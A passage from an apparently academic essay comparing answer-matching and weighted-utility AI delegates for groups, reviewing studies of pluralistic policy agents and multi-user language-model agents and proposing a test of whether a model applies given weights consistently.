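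A model that matches the mix of answers in a group can act differently from one that maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose an outsider repeatedly offers one unit of nature for 2 units of knowledge. Ana would accept and Ben would refuse, so a model that matches their answers accepts half the time. With equal weights on the original utilities, a delegate that maximises the sum always refuses, because Ben would lose more than Ana would gain. A mixture of answers is useful for describing what a community thinks, but it leaves out how much each answer matters to the people who give it.

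The mixture still needs weights. Wu and Bodhwani warn that if every perspective has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. They also show that a model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting every group in it. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group choose an answer, a model that reverses these figures still gets the overall 50 percent right.

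Other researchers give each person their own agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three-person bargaining games with AI help. In some games, this help was a delegate that acted for a player without asking for approval. Each delegate served one player, so the group's decision still came from bargaining.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards a joint decision. An agent interviews each person and then speaks for them in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. In the main experiments, the groups had to divide a budget between four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. No formula combines the members' preferences, so the drafting AI has to judge what the discussion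 supports.

The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions with simulated people and measured how close the final budget came to what each person wanted. People got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agents to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models in the experiment. In effect, these features changed people's weights without anyone deciding that they should, so Ana's values could count for more than Ben's because her agent wrote longer messages.

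Participants still mostly liked the process. In a separate experiment, 746 participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an agent represented them, 7.6 when they joined the discussion themselves, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the weights were fair, since they couldn't easily see how much influence their agent had. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that agents for larger populations could work in committees whose proposals go to other committees. Mori's theorem suggests that the results could then depend on which agents are on which committee.

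*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) assumes that a user's utility is close to a weighted sum of the utilities of several competing AI systems. The formula resembles Nascimento's approximate version of the theorem, but the paper has one person dealing with many AIs instead of one AI acting for a group. Its weighted sum is an assumption about how the AIs' interests relate to the user's.

The closest match to Ana and Ben's delegate is the agent described in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that developers usually reduce people's preferences to a single reward and train language models to serve one user at a time. Its agent instead serves several users by choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of their utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Someone outside the system sets the weights.

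Their tests of 26 models cover three special cases, each with its own fixed rules. In the first, users give conflicting instructions and the model must follow whoever has more authority. The chief executive's request then overrides an engineer's, no matter how much more the engineer cares about the outcome. No finite weights can guarantee this for every possible strength of preference, and a group that ranked lotteries this way would violate continuity. In the second, the model must withhold confidential information from users who aren't allowed to see it. In the third, it must schedule a meeting, weighting participants equally and choosing a time when everyone required to attend can do so.

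Leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. These results are relevant to whether a model could reliably carry out a community's instructions. They don't show whether it could trade one member's values against another's, because Yang and colleagues leave more general ways of combining preferences to future work.

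A fairly simple, direct test would be to give a model Ana's and Ben's utilities and a pair of weights, then offer it the trades and coin tosses in these examples. Researchers could check whether its choices fit the weights, whether it uses the same exchange rate when asked to value nature in terms of knowledge as when asked to value knowledge in terms of nature, and whether adding an offer that nobody wants changes its choice. A model that failed would not be using the weighted sum, even if it had been instructed to.
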